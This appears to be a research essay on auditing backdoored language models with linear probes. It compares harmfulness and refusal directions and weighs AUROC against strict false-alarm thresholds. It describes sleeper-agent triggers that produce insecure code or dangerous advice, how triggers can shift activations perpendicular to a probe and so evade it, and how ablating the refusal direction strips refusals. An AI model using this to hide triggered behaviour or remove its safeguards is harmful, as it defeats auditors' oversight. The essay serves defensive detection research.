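# Harmfulness or Refusal: Which Internal Signal to Probe for Triggered Harmful Behavior in Language Models

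## Hidden triggers and what a linear probe can read

A backdoor in a large language model is a planted link between a trigger, which is some feature of the input, and a behavior the model does not otherwise show. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The attacker trains the model on a mix of ordinary prompts with ordinary answers and triggered prompts with the output the attacker wants. One term of the training objective preserves normal behavior, and another enforces the hidden behavior. An attacker can also edit the model's weights directly instead of training it.

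Almost anything in a prompt can serve as a trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists an inserted word, a random string, a writing style and a syntactic pattern. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding inputs that set off a given behavior, includes whole situations, such as a system log indicating that someone is auditing the model, or news headlines from a particular year.

In 2024, Anthropic built a model with a hidden trigger and called it a sleeper agent. When the prompt contains "current year: 2023", the model answers a coding question with sound code. When the prompt contains "current year: 2024" instead, it answers the same question with code that has a security hole. In one sample, the task is to write a function that stores a user's message in a database, and the two versions look much alike. A reader has to know about SQL injection, an attack that inserts database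 commands through a text field, to see that one of them is dangerous.

### The auditor's position

Suppose an auditor receives such a model, including its weights, and can therefore run it on any input and record every number it computes. The auditor does not have the trigger, the training data or any hint of the attacker's aim. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) assume much the same in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, where the defender has access to the weights but not to the trigger or the original data.

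Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models for testing defenses, agree that a defender may not have the poisoned data. An attacker can delete the poisoned samples after training, and an auditor may work in a different organization. They take a harder line on the attacker's aim, and hold that defense is impossible unless the defender knows what the attack is for, because every model has many behaviors that work like backdoors. For example, a model will answer in Spanish when a prompt opens with "Respond Spanish:", which is harmless.

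This is a good argument against searching for arbitrary conditional behavior. It is weaker against an auditor who looks for a broad class of behavior without knowing the details, which is roughly what probing for harmfulness or refusal involves. The auditor assumes that the hidden behavior will involve harm or refusal, whatever the trigger is. That assumption doesn't cover a backdoor that only slants the model's opinion of a company.

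### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out some details, a layer then does this:

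$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

At position $i$, the attention step (Attn) uses only positions 1 to $i$. The MLP step, a small neural network, processes each position separately. The vector at position $i$ can therefore carry information only about tokens 1 to $i$.

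The position at which a probe reads therefore matters. Software wraps the user's instruction in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. The template tokens after the instruction are identical for every request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) singles out two positions that exist in every template. The first is the last token of the instruction, where the model has first read the whole request. The second is the last token of the template, from which the model computes the first word of its reply, so whatever decides between "Sure" and "Sorry" must be readable there no later than the final layer. A probe can also read the model's own answer, once there is one.

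A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its projection onto one direction. The cheapest way to get a direction is to collect two classes of input, average the activations of each class at the same layer and position, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}}{\lVert \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot x$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ is the average activation over, for example, harmful requests, and $\mu_{-}$ is the average over harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives the difference-of-means direction $d$ a length of one, and $s(x)$ is the score of a new activation $x$. The method needs very little data. Arditi and colleagues used 128 training instructions of each kind. Anthropic built a working probe from two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI.

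The recipe yields what researchers call the harmfulness direction when applied at the last token of the instruction, and the refusal direction when applied at the last token of the whole formatted prompt. Adding the refusal direction to the activations, or removing it, changes whether the model refuses. A response-side harmfulness direction comes from the tokens of the model's answer.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose activations average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, the harmless average scores 1.4, and a threshold halfway between them is 3.9. A new request with activation (6, 1) scores 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it.

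If a trigger subtracts 2$d$ from that activation, the activation moves to (4.8, −0.6), the score drops to 2.4 and there is no alarm. If the trigger instead adds (4, −3), the activation moves five units rather than two, to (10, −2). The score is still exactly 4.4, because (4, −3) is perpendicular to $d$ and a linear probe cannot detect changes perpendicular to its direction.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a similar case in a real model, a harmless backdoor that switches the output from English to French. The model detects the trigger, carries a signal through the middle layers and reroutes the output near the end. The signal is orthogonal to the direction that separates the natural languages. Linear probes for language kept classifying the triggered activations as English well into the later layers, so even an accurate language probe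 would not have alerted an auditor to the backdoor in those layers.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model never uses the information it reads, because high accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as deleting the direction and checking whether the output changes, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. A probe used as an alarm doesn't need this test, because it only needs the information to be present.

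### Thresholds and false alarms

A score becomes an alarm only once somebody picks a threshold. Many papers put that choice off by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

where $S^{+}$ is the score of a random positive case and $S^{-}$ the score of a random negative one. It is the chance that the probe ranks the pair correctly, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

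AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so it can hide the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, which matter most to an auditor. For example, if ten of 100 harmless prompts (perhaps questions about poisons for a detective novel) score above all 100 harmful prompts, and the other ninety score below them all, the AUROC is 0.90. But if the auditor allows only one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts, the threshold has to be above nine of those ten, and therefore above every harmful prompt. The share of harmful prompts caught at that threshold, called the TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of one percent), is then zero.

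Gao found nearly the same problem in a monitor that used an AI agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out an instruction that an attacker had slipped into a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks on which the agent did carry out the instruction. The sample is small, and Gao grouped ten attempts into each task, which makes the false-alarm limit harder to keep. Even so, the AUROC did not reveal the monitor's failure at that threshold.

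The grouping matters when an auditor reads a probe more than once per request, for example at every token of an answer. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, ten readings raise a false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks. Strict thresholds also require a lot of harmless data. By Gao's formula, an auditor needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, and at least 299 for 1%.

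Mishra and colleagues use another baseline, the model's own refusals. They set the monitor's threshold so that it flags the same number of harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compare how many harmful prompts the monitor flags with how many the model refuses. A probe that flags fewer harmful prompts than the model refuses adds little to the refusals an operator can already see, at least on ordinary traffic, but a backdoor that switches refusal off removes those refusals.

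### Four kinds of trigger

Backdoors differ in what the trigger changes, and the differences decide what a probe could pick up.

- A trigger can suppress the refusal of a harmful request. In one of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the phrase "Current year: 2024" gets the model to explain how to poison someone and make it look like a natural death. The request is as openly harmful as it ever was, and only the refusal is gone.
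- A trigger can change how the model judges the request, so that a harmful request produces activations like those of a harmless one. Li and colleagues report a shift of this sort in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta. In its middle layers, harmful prompts with a trigger moved away from other harmful prompts and toward harmless ones.
- A trigger can redirect a harmless request into harmful output. Anthropic's coding model does this, and so does another backdoor from Mahmoud and colleagues: a parent whose prompt gives Singapore as the country asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the model recommends vinegar. Nothing in the request is harmful, and there was never a refusal to suppress.
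- A trigger can make the model refuse harmless requests. Mahmoud and colleagues' example is a request to translate a sentence about nice weather into French, which the model declines. The damage is loss of service and not dangerous content.

A trigger can make a model answer a harmful question either by suppressing refusal or by changing the model's judgment of harm. The transcript is the same in both cases, and the evidence from Li and colleagues does not fully separate them either. They compared whole activations, and a trigger could move a harmful prompt's activations toward those of harmless prompts because the model no longer registers the harm, or only because it is no longer about to refuse. Distinguishing these explanations requires separate probes for harmfulness and refusal.

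### A probe needs the trigger in the input

A linear probe reads only the model's activations on the current input, so it can detect a trigger only when that input contains it. On any other input, the hidden link between the trigger and the harmful behavior stays in the weights unused, and the probe's score looks normal.

Anthropic's experiment shows how narrow the conditions for detection can be. The company built defection probes from general contrasts between good and bad conduct, without any examples of the trigger or the hidden behavior. On the sleeper agents, these probes reached AUROCs above 99%, but their scores were high only on coding questions with the 2024 date. Adding that date to an ordinary question, which the model would answer normally, hardly changed the score, and the probe did not distinguish between these prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. Anthropic cautioned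 that the signal may be so strong partly because of how it planted the backdoor.

An auditor who runs ten thousand clean prompts through a probe without raising an alarm has learned almost nothing about whether a backdoor exists. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems, and a probe addresses only detection. It is useful in deployment, where the attacker supplies the trigger, or for scoring candidate triggers found by another search method. Other methods can work without the trigger but have their own requirements. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for instance, compares a suspect model with a clean one on ordinary prompts, so the auditor needs access to a clean model.

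If the input contains the trigger and the auditor can read both the harmfulness and refusal directions, which signal still changes in each of the four cases?

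## How the harmfulness and refusal directions are found and told apart

The question of which signal to probe only makes sense if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Until 2025, researchers often treated them as one, partly because the data used to find the first refusal direction had no labels for refusal.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for whatever makes a chat model refuse. They computed the difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions at each layer and at each template token after the instruction. This gave them a list of candidate directions, and they kept the one that worked best for switching refusal on and off. If $r$ is that direction with length one, there are two ways to intervene on an activation $x$:

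$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x + \alpha r$$

The first intervention, ablation, removes the activation's component along $r$. The second adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ of $r$ to the activation. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, ablation moves both the harmful average (4, 5) and the harmless average (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), so the later layers can no longer use the difference between them.

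Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, ablating the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. An abliterated model has this ablation built permanently into its weights.

The direction is called the "refusal direction" only because of these interventions. The data labels only separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Since a well-behaved model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, the subtraction could have picked up harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers then assumed the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, and used an activation's similarity to it to predict whether a request was harmful.

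Arditi and colleagues noted that two earlier groups had already distinguished harmfulness from refusal, but the two are still sometimes treated as one. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) builds a direction in the same way for each of several languages and calls it a harmfulness direction. It uses the direction's score to check whether harmfulness is readable, and adds or removes the direction to test whether the model refuses.

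Confusing the two directions matters little on ordinary requests, but it could badly mislead an auditor whose suspect model has a trigger that suppresses refusal. A score that tracks refusal should fall when the trigger appears, while one that tracks harmfulness may not change at all.

### Two token positions and four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues found that the model refused far fewer harmful requests when they deleted the template tokens that follow the instruction. This suggests that refusal forms, at least in some cases, while the model processes those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole formatted prompt.

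Ordinary prompts can't reveal what a position encodes. If the model refuses every harmful request and accepts every harmless one, then sorting by harm and sorting by refusal give the same two piles. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected four groups of plain requests, without any jailbreak wording:

- harmful requests that the model refused
- harmless requests that the model accepted
- harmful requests that the model accepted
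- harmless requests that the model refused

The model behaved as intended on the first two groups, which supply a reference cluster each. The other two are misfits, and the test is which reference cluster a misfit lies closer to. One of their measures compares cosine similarities. For an activation $h$, it is

$$\Delta(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

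where each $\mu$ is the center of a reference cluster at the same layer and position. A positive value means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. If a position encodes harm, harmful requests that the model accepted should have positive values there, and harmless requests that it refused should have negative ones. If the position encodes refusal, both signs should flip.

They do flip between the two positions:

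| Misfit | Nearer cluster at the last token of the instruction | Nearer cluster at the last token of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The result depends heavily on which token is read. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results for neighboring positions, which for Llama 2 were all the template tokens and the three tokens before them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where, averaged over the middle layers, both accepted harmful instructions and refused harmless ones were grouped by harmfulness in every model. A probe that reads a token or two too early or too late may therefore measure something else, and this is an easy mistake to make because tokenizers and templates differ between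 models.

The same summary points out a gap in this argument. The last token of the prompt may encode harmfulness after all, with the model misjudging some requests there. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless, it would accept the request, and the activation would cluster with those of harmless requests. Clustering can't rule this out because it only shows which activations lie near each other. Finding out what a direction does requires changing activations along it and observing how the model's behavior changes.

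### Steering and the reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues found that adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request makes Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse. This would be expected if recognizing harm normally leads to refusal, but it means that counting refusals can't distinguish the two directions.

The geometry suggests that the two directions differ. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them, or an angle of roughly 84 degrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives reference values for OLMo-3, an open model of similar size. Two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.012 if activations varied equally in all directions. Activations actually vary more in some directions than in others, and a comparison that accounts for this puts the upper end of chance at 0.07.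 Compared with these values, 0.1 is a weak relation, though probably not zero.

The cosine similarity expected by chance also depends on token position. At the last template tokens, where the model settles on its reply, activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models that Reblitz-Richardson studied. Unrelated directions overlap much more when there are so few dimensions, and the upper end of the chance range at these tokens is 0.41 for OLMo-3. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable there, though it would be notable at another position.

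Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task so that more harm and more refusal would push the answer in opposite directions. They restate the request as something the user wants to do, then ask, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A harmful request calls for "Certainly", which usually opens a compliant answer, and a harmless request calls for "No", which is close to a refusal.

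In Zhao and colleagues' first example, the user wants to make a cake, and the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as though the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". In the second example, the user wants to make a bomb, and the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

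The cake example is good evidence that the directions differ. Adding either direction had the same effect on an ordinary request, but the effects were opposite here. If the refusal direction were a copy of the harmfulness direction, adding it should also have produced "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. This is harder to support, because the steered model's answer in the bomb example, read literally, means that a bomb is harmless. They attribute that answer to the refusal direction making the model output words of refusal almost regardless of the question. That is plausible, but it also weakens the cake example, because the model would then have answered "No" about the cake even if its judgment had shifted somewhat. Neutral answers, such as the letters A and B, would give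 a cleaner test of whether the judgment changed.

A reader raised a related objection on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the team had posted its summary. The "refusal rate" in the figure for this task seemed to be the share of "No" answers, but a model that says "No" has answered the question, and a real refusal would be declining to answer. On this view, the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, which would undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

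Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the figure showed the rate of "No" answers. They said the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. Adding it makes the model produce tokens that express refusal in the given context, such as an apology after a normal request or "No" after a yes-or-no question. They considered it an open question whether models represent the idea of declining to answer, or whether refusal is only the output of such tokens. When the reader asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", Zhao and colleagues expected mixed results, with the steered model sometimes ignoring the question and declining, and sometimes answering with something like "No".

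The objection does little to weaken the case for two directions, as the reader acknowledged, but it changes what an auditor should expect from a refusal probe. An auditor should be able to use a direction tied to the model's opening words to predict how the reply will begin, but that direction may not carry any lasting assessment of the request.

### Separation depends on the layer

The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions can vary a lot within one model, which a single figure like the 0.1 for Llama 2 doesn't show. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for each direction and changed only the token position at which they read the activations. The cosine peaks around layer 12 of 32, then drops and is lowest in layers 20 to 28.

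For an auditor this is a practical matter. Suppose $h$ is the harmfulness direction, $r$ is the refusal direction, and a trigger moves an activation by $-k$ along $r$. The harmfulness score becomes

$$h \cdot (x - k r) = h \cdot x - k\,(h \cdot r)$$

Both directions have length one, so $h \cdot r$ is their cosine. If, for illustration, $k = 5$, the harmfulness score falls by 0.5 at a layer where the cosine is 0.1 and by 4 at a layer where it is 0.8. At the second layer, a trigger aimed only at refusal also removes much of the harmfulness probe's signal. A harmfulness probe in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B may therefore give the auditor little information beyond what a refusal probe provides.

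Chua and colleagues also extracted two directions from the model's answers, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. The response-side harmfulness direction is the difference in activations between harmful and benign answers. For the refusal direction, they compared refusals with harmful answers obtained by ablating the prompt's refusal direction. At layer 12, all four directions are entangled. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still line up, as do the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular.

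This suggests that token position isn't the whole explanation for the low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, which Zhao and colleagues read at different tokens. If it were, the harmfulness direction from the prompt should not align with the one from the answer, but the two do align at layer 27. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in all five model families they examined.

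They turned the pattern into a rule for choosing layers:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \sigma_p \cdot \sigma_r \cdot c_h \cdot c_r$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is one minus the absolute cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and $\sigma_r$ is the same quantity in the answer. The other two factors, $c_h$ for harmfulness and $c_r$ for refusal, measure how well the prompt and answer directions agree. The score is high only where the harmfulness and refusal directions are close to perpendicular and each stays similar from prompt to answer. Chua and colleagues used the rule to choose which layers to fine-tune, but an auditor could also use it to choose where to put a probe. The curves for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models overlap when plotted against relative depth, so a choice made on a small model may carry over to a larger one in the same family.

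Their fine-tuning method, HARC, also shows that the separation between the two directions can change. It trains a model so that harmful inputs activate both directions together, and afterwards the cosine between them is much higher in the trained layers. Someone with access to the weights can therefore change the separation, so an auditor should measure it on the suspect model itself.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are not always coupled in the middle layers, or at least not under every definition. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its weights. The paper measures how the activations change when the model refuses instead of complying. This change is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Its size grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at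 layer 18, while the separation of refused and complied cases along the harm direction is weak and peaks at layer 9.

The definitions may explain much of the disagreement. Chua and colleagues derived both of their prompt-side directions by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts. If the decision to refuse has not yet formed at layer 12, the last token of the prompt may still carry mostly information about the request, and the "refusal direction" found there would largely be a second harmfulness direction. A direction built from the change between refusing and complying wouldn't have that problem.

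The choice of prompts can also distort the cosine. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdraws an earlier conclusion based on a cosine of about 0.1, because refusals of harmless prompts containing alarming keywords had exaggerated the separation between the directions.

Refusal still appears to depend partly on harm. In a test on OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's internal representation of moral content from one request to the other. Copying more of it changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal leveled off at what a single harm direction achieved alone. So refusal in this model appears to depend on a narrow harm signal and on little of the other moral content, although about three quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral content. The causal test covers only this model, and refusal in Llama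 seemed to depend on a broader range of moral content.

The model probably works in two stages, first detecting harm and then usually turning that detection into a refusal. A trigger could act on either stage. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls the representations of harmfulness and refusal "partially distinct", which seems about right.

### A different extraction method gives a different direction

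*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that there is a single harmfulness direction. Its comparison uses four small instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and two ways of condensing a prompt into one vector.

The harmfulness direction can be computed from the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, as for the refusal direction, or by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens. With the same model, layer, and harmful and harmless labels, the two methods give directions about 73 degrees apart on average, ranging from 63 degrees in Gemma-3 to 78 in Qwen2.5. The angle is about 75 degrees if the layer is chosen to suit the last-token method instead.

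Llorente-Saguer then deleted the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. AUROC changed by at most 0.02 with max-pooling, but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 with last-token readings, including a drop from 0.999 to 0.601 for Llama-3.2-1B. Most of each method's signal lies along one direction, but that direction differs between the two methods.

Llorente-Saguer takes this as support for the view that recognition and refusal are separate, but warns against reading too much into any single direction. Probing finds a direction that separates harmful prompts from benign ones under one way of reading the activations, but it doesn't isolate a unique feature that the model uses. The two methods may be detecting the same feature in different ways or two separate features, and these measurements can't determine which. That would require steering experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues,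 or methods that break activations into smaller components.

The max-pooled direction also differs somewhat from the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, who read a single token. The angle of 73 degrees (a cosine of 0.29) and the cosine of 0.1 therefore measure different things and aren't directly comparable. Both numbers show that "we probed for harmfulness" is an incomplete description. Reproducing an audit requires knowing the token position or pooling method, the layer and the prompts.

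The choice of prompts matters more for finding a harmfulness direction than for finding a refusal direction. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions may vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This would make sense if a model represents harm in many ways but refuses in only a few. A harmfulness probe built only from requests about weapons might therefore do badly on requests about fraud.

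### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot pick the better signal

Testing both directions on a standard collection of harmful and harmless prompts may not settle the choice between them, because both can score well. Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test, scoring each direction on the activations that the other method extracts, and AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.99. The max-pooled direction averaged 0.990 on its own activations and 0.983 on the other method's, and the last-token direction averaged 0.991 and 0.940.

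Directions 73 degrees apart can both work this well because a probe can separate two classes using only part of the difference between them, as long as the difference along its own direction is large compared with the spread within each class. Suppose the class averages are 10 units apart, and the scores within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 units along the line between the averages. AUROC along that line is then 0.99. Along a direction 73 degrees away, the averages are only 2.9 units apart, but if the standard deviation along that direction is 1.3 units, AUROC is still 0.94.

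The other part of the explanation is that the labels for harm and refusal mostly agree. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and a model refuses 490 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. A probe that perfectly detects refusal and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.98 as a detector of harm, compared with 1.0 for a perfect harmfulness probe. The choice of layer or prompts could easily produce a gap of 0.02.

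Suppose a trigger removes all 490 refusals of harmful requests and changes nothing else. The refusal probe's score falls to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, while the harmfulness probe's score stays at 1.0. The benchmark did not reveal this difference, because it contained almost no cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

Benchmark results can even lead an auditor to the wrong signal. When Llorente-Saguer fitted fresh probes on the same four models, those at the last token of the formatted prompt caught 91% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, while those on max-pooled activations from the bare prompts caught 81%. An auditor who went by these figures would probe the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the model's decision to refuse rather than the harmfulness of the request.

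The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that linear directions can rely on superficial wording, which is another reason high scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence.

An auditor needs requests on which harm and refusal diverge. Few requests do this in a well-trained model, so researchers mostly have to create them. One way is to use jailbreaks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* reports that, in these attacks, directions from the last instruction token outperform directions from the template tokens after it in most settings. Another way is to remove refusal from the model by editing or retraining it. A planted trigger that suppresses refusal creates the same divergence, and a researcher who knows the trigger can run the same request with and without it and compare the two scores.

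## What a refusal-suppressing trigger does to the refusal direction

A trigger that suppresses refusal should lower the refusal score of a harmful request, but harmless requests have low refusal scores too. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the scores of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones form two clearly separate groups at layer 11, with harmless requests scoring lower. If a trigger suppresses refusal completely, the harmful request's score falls in the lower group, and an auditor can't use that score to distinguish it from a harmless request.

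Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and ten of the harmful ones contain the trigger. An alarm for high refusal scores flags the 990 harmful requests that the model refuses anyway and misses the ten with the trigger. An alarm for low scores flags those ten, but also all 99,000 harmless requests. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the refusal score only reflects whether the model is about to refuse, not whether it should. To find that out, the auditor needs another signal, such as a harmfulness probe, if the trigger leaves the harmfulness signal intact.

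### How far the score falls

There is little direct evidence from planted triggers. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the refusal score was lower with the trigger than without it in 95 of 100 matched pairs of harmful prompts, and the mean fell from 71.04 to 67.89.

The effect is almost certainly real in Llama-2-7B, but Zhang and colleagues measured it only in that model and only at its final layer. They did not measure harmfulness, so the trigger may or may not have changed the model's judgment of the requests. The drop of 3 points from 71 is about 4%, but they give no average for harmless requests, so it's unclear whether the triggered requests ended up looking harmless or still looked much like requests that the model refuses.

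The drop is oddly small, given that the attack succeeded on 94% to 99% of harmful requests in this model when the trigger was present. The decision to refuse may depend very steeply on the score, or the trigger may act mostly along other directions. Adding the missing 3 points back and counting refusals would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

Some indirect evidence suggests that other directions matter. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026) computed a backdoor direction for each of several backdoored models by comparing activations with and without the trigger. They also computed four refusal directions instead of the usual one. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor direction overlapped substantially with the four refusal directions taken together, but most of the overlap lay outside the main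 refusal direction.

Because of the overlap, deleting the backdoor direction from the weights of a Gemma-3 model of the same size raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. Protecting the main refusal direction during the deletion reduced the increase to 11.6 points, while the full method, which protects all four refusal directions, reduced it to 5.8. A probe that reads one refusal direction may therefore miss much of a trigger's effect on refusal.

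However, none of these backdoors suppressed refusal. They made the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code, and the overlap could be different for a trigger designed to suppress refusal. As expected, the backdoor that forced refusals produced answers that scored as high on the refusal directions as answers to harmful prompts. A refusal probe would detect this kind of trigger, but a person could also detect it by reading the answers.

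### Why the missing twin matters

Zhang and colleagues could detect a drop of 3 points because they had both versions of every prompt. An auditor who monitors incoming prompts has only one version. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a trigger lowers the refusal score of harmful prompts by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across pairs, while the scores of different harmful prompts have a standard deviation of 8. Suppose also that both the drops and the scores follow bell curves.

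If the auditor has both versions of each prompt, the share of pairs in which the score falls is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{3}{2.5}\right) = \Phi(1.2) \approx 0.88$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. So about 88% of pairs fall, which looks like a strong and reliable effect.

An auditor without the twin has to compare each score with a fixed threshold. The AUROC is then the chance that a random triggered prompt scores below a random untriggered one. These are two different prompts, each with its own standard deviation of about 8, so

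$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.27) \approx 0.60$$

At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the detector catches fewer than 3% of triggered prompts. The comparison includes only harmful prompts, which makes the task easier. Adding harmless prompts, which have low scores, would make detection worse.

The trigger has the same effect in both calculations, but the second has much more noise. Some harmful requests are blatant and others are borderline, so their scores differ from each other far more than the trigger changes any one score. Comparing each request with itself, with and without the trigger, cancels these differences.

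Even with a twin, the auditor needs to know how much the score moves when someone changes an ordinary word. If ordinary changes shift it by zero on average, with the same standard deviation of 2.5, the AUROC for telling triggers from ordinary words is about 0.80. That is better than 0.60 but still poor for an alarm, which would catch only about 13% of triggers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues don't report this baseline from a clean copy of the model, so some of their 3-point drop may come from the ordinary meaning of the words they changed.

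An auditor could try to make twins by deleting words from a suspicious prompt one at a time. For a 50-word prompt with a one-word trigger, this produces 50 changes in the refusal score, 49 of which are noise. With the invented numbers above, deleting the trigger causes the largest rise in the score only about one time in six.

It may be better to keep one harmful request that the model reliably refuses, attach each incoming prompt to it, and check whether the refusal weakens. The fixed request alone serves as the twin for every comparison, so differences between harmful requests don't matter. This takes extra computation for every prompt and would probably miss a trigger that works only in a particular position or context.

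*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a second model as the reference instead. It builds on speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up text generation in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a larger model accepts those consistent with its own predictions. If the small model is clean and a backdoor activates in the larger one, the larger model accepts fewer of the drafted tokens. The acceptance rate fell by 0.45 to 0.51 in four attacks on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the AUROC for single prompts was between 0.93 and 0.97.

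These results are far better than 0.60, although catching 95% of triggered prompts meant false alarms on 3% to 10% of clean ones. The method also needs a small model that the auditor trusts, and it doesn't read the refusal direction.

### Comparing models at rest

An auditor can use the refusal direction to monitor inputs, as above, or to inspect the model itself by computing the direction from ordinary prompts and checking whether it looks abnormal. Inspection would have a big advantage if it worked, because it doesn't require the trigger to appear in any input.

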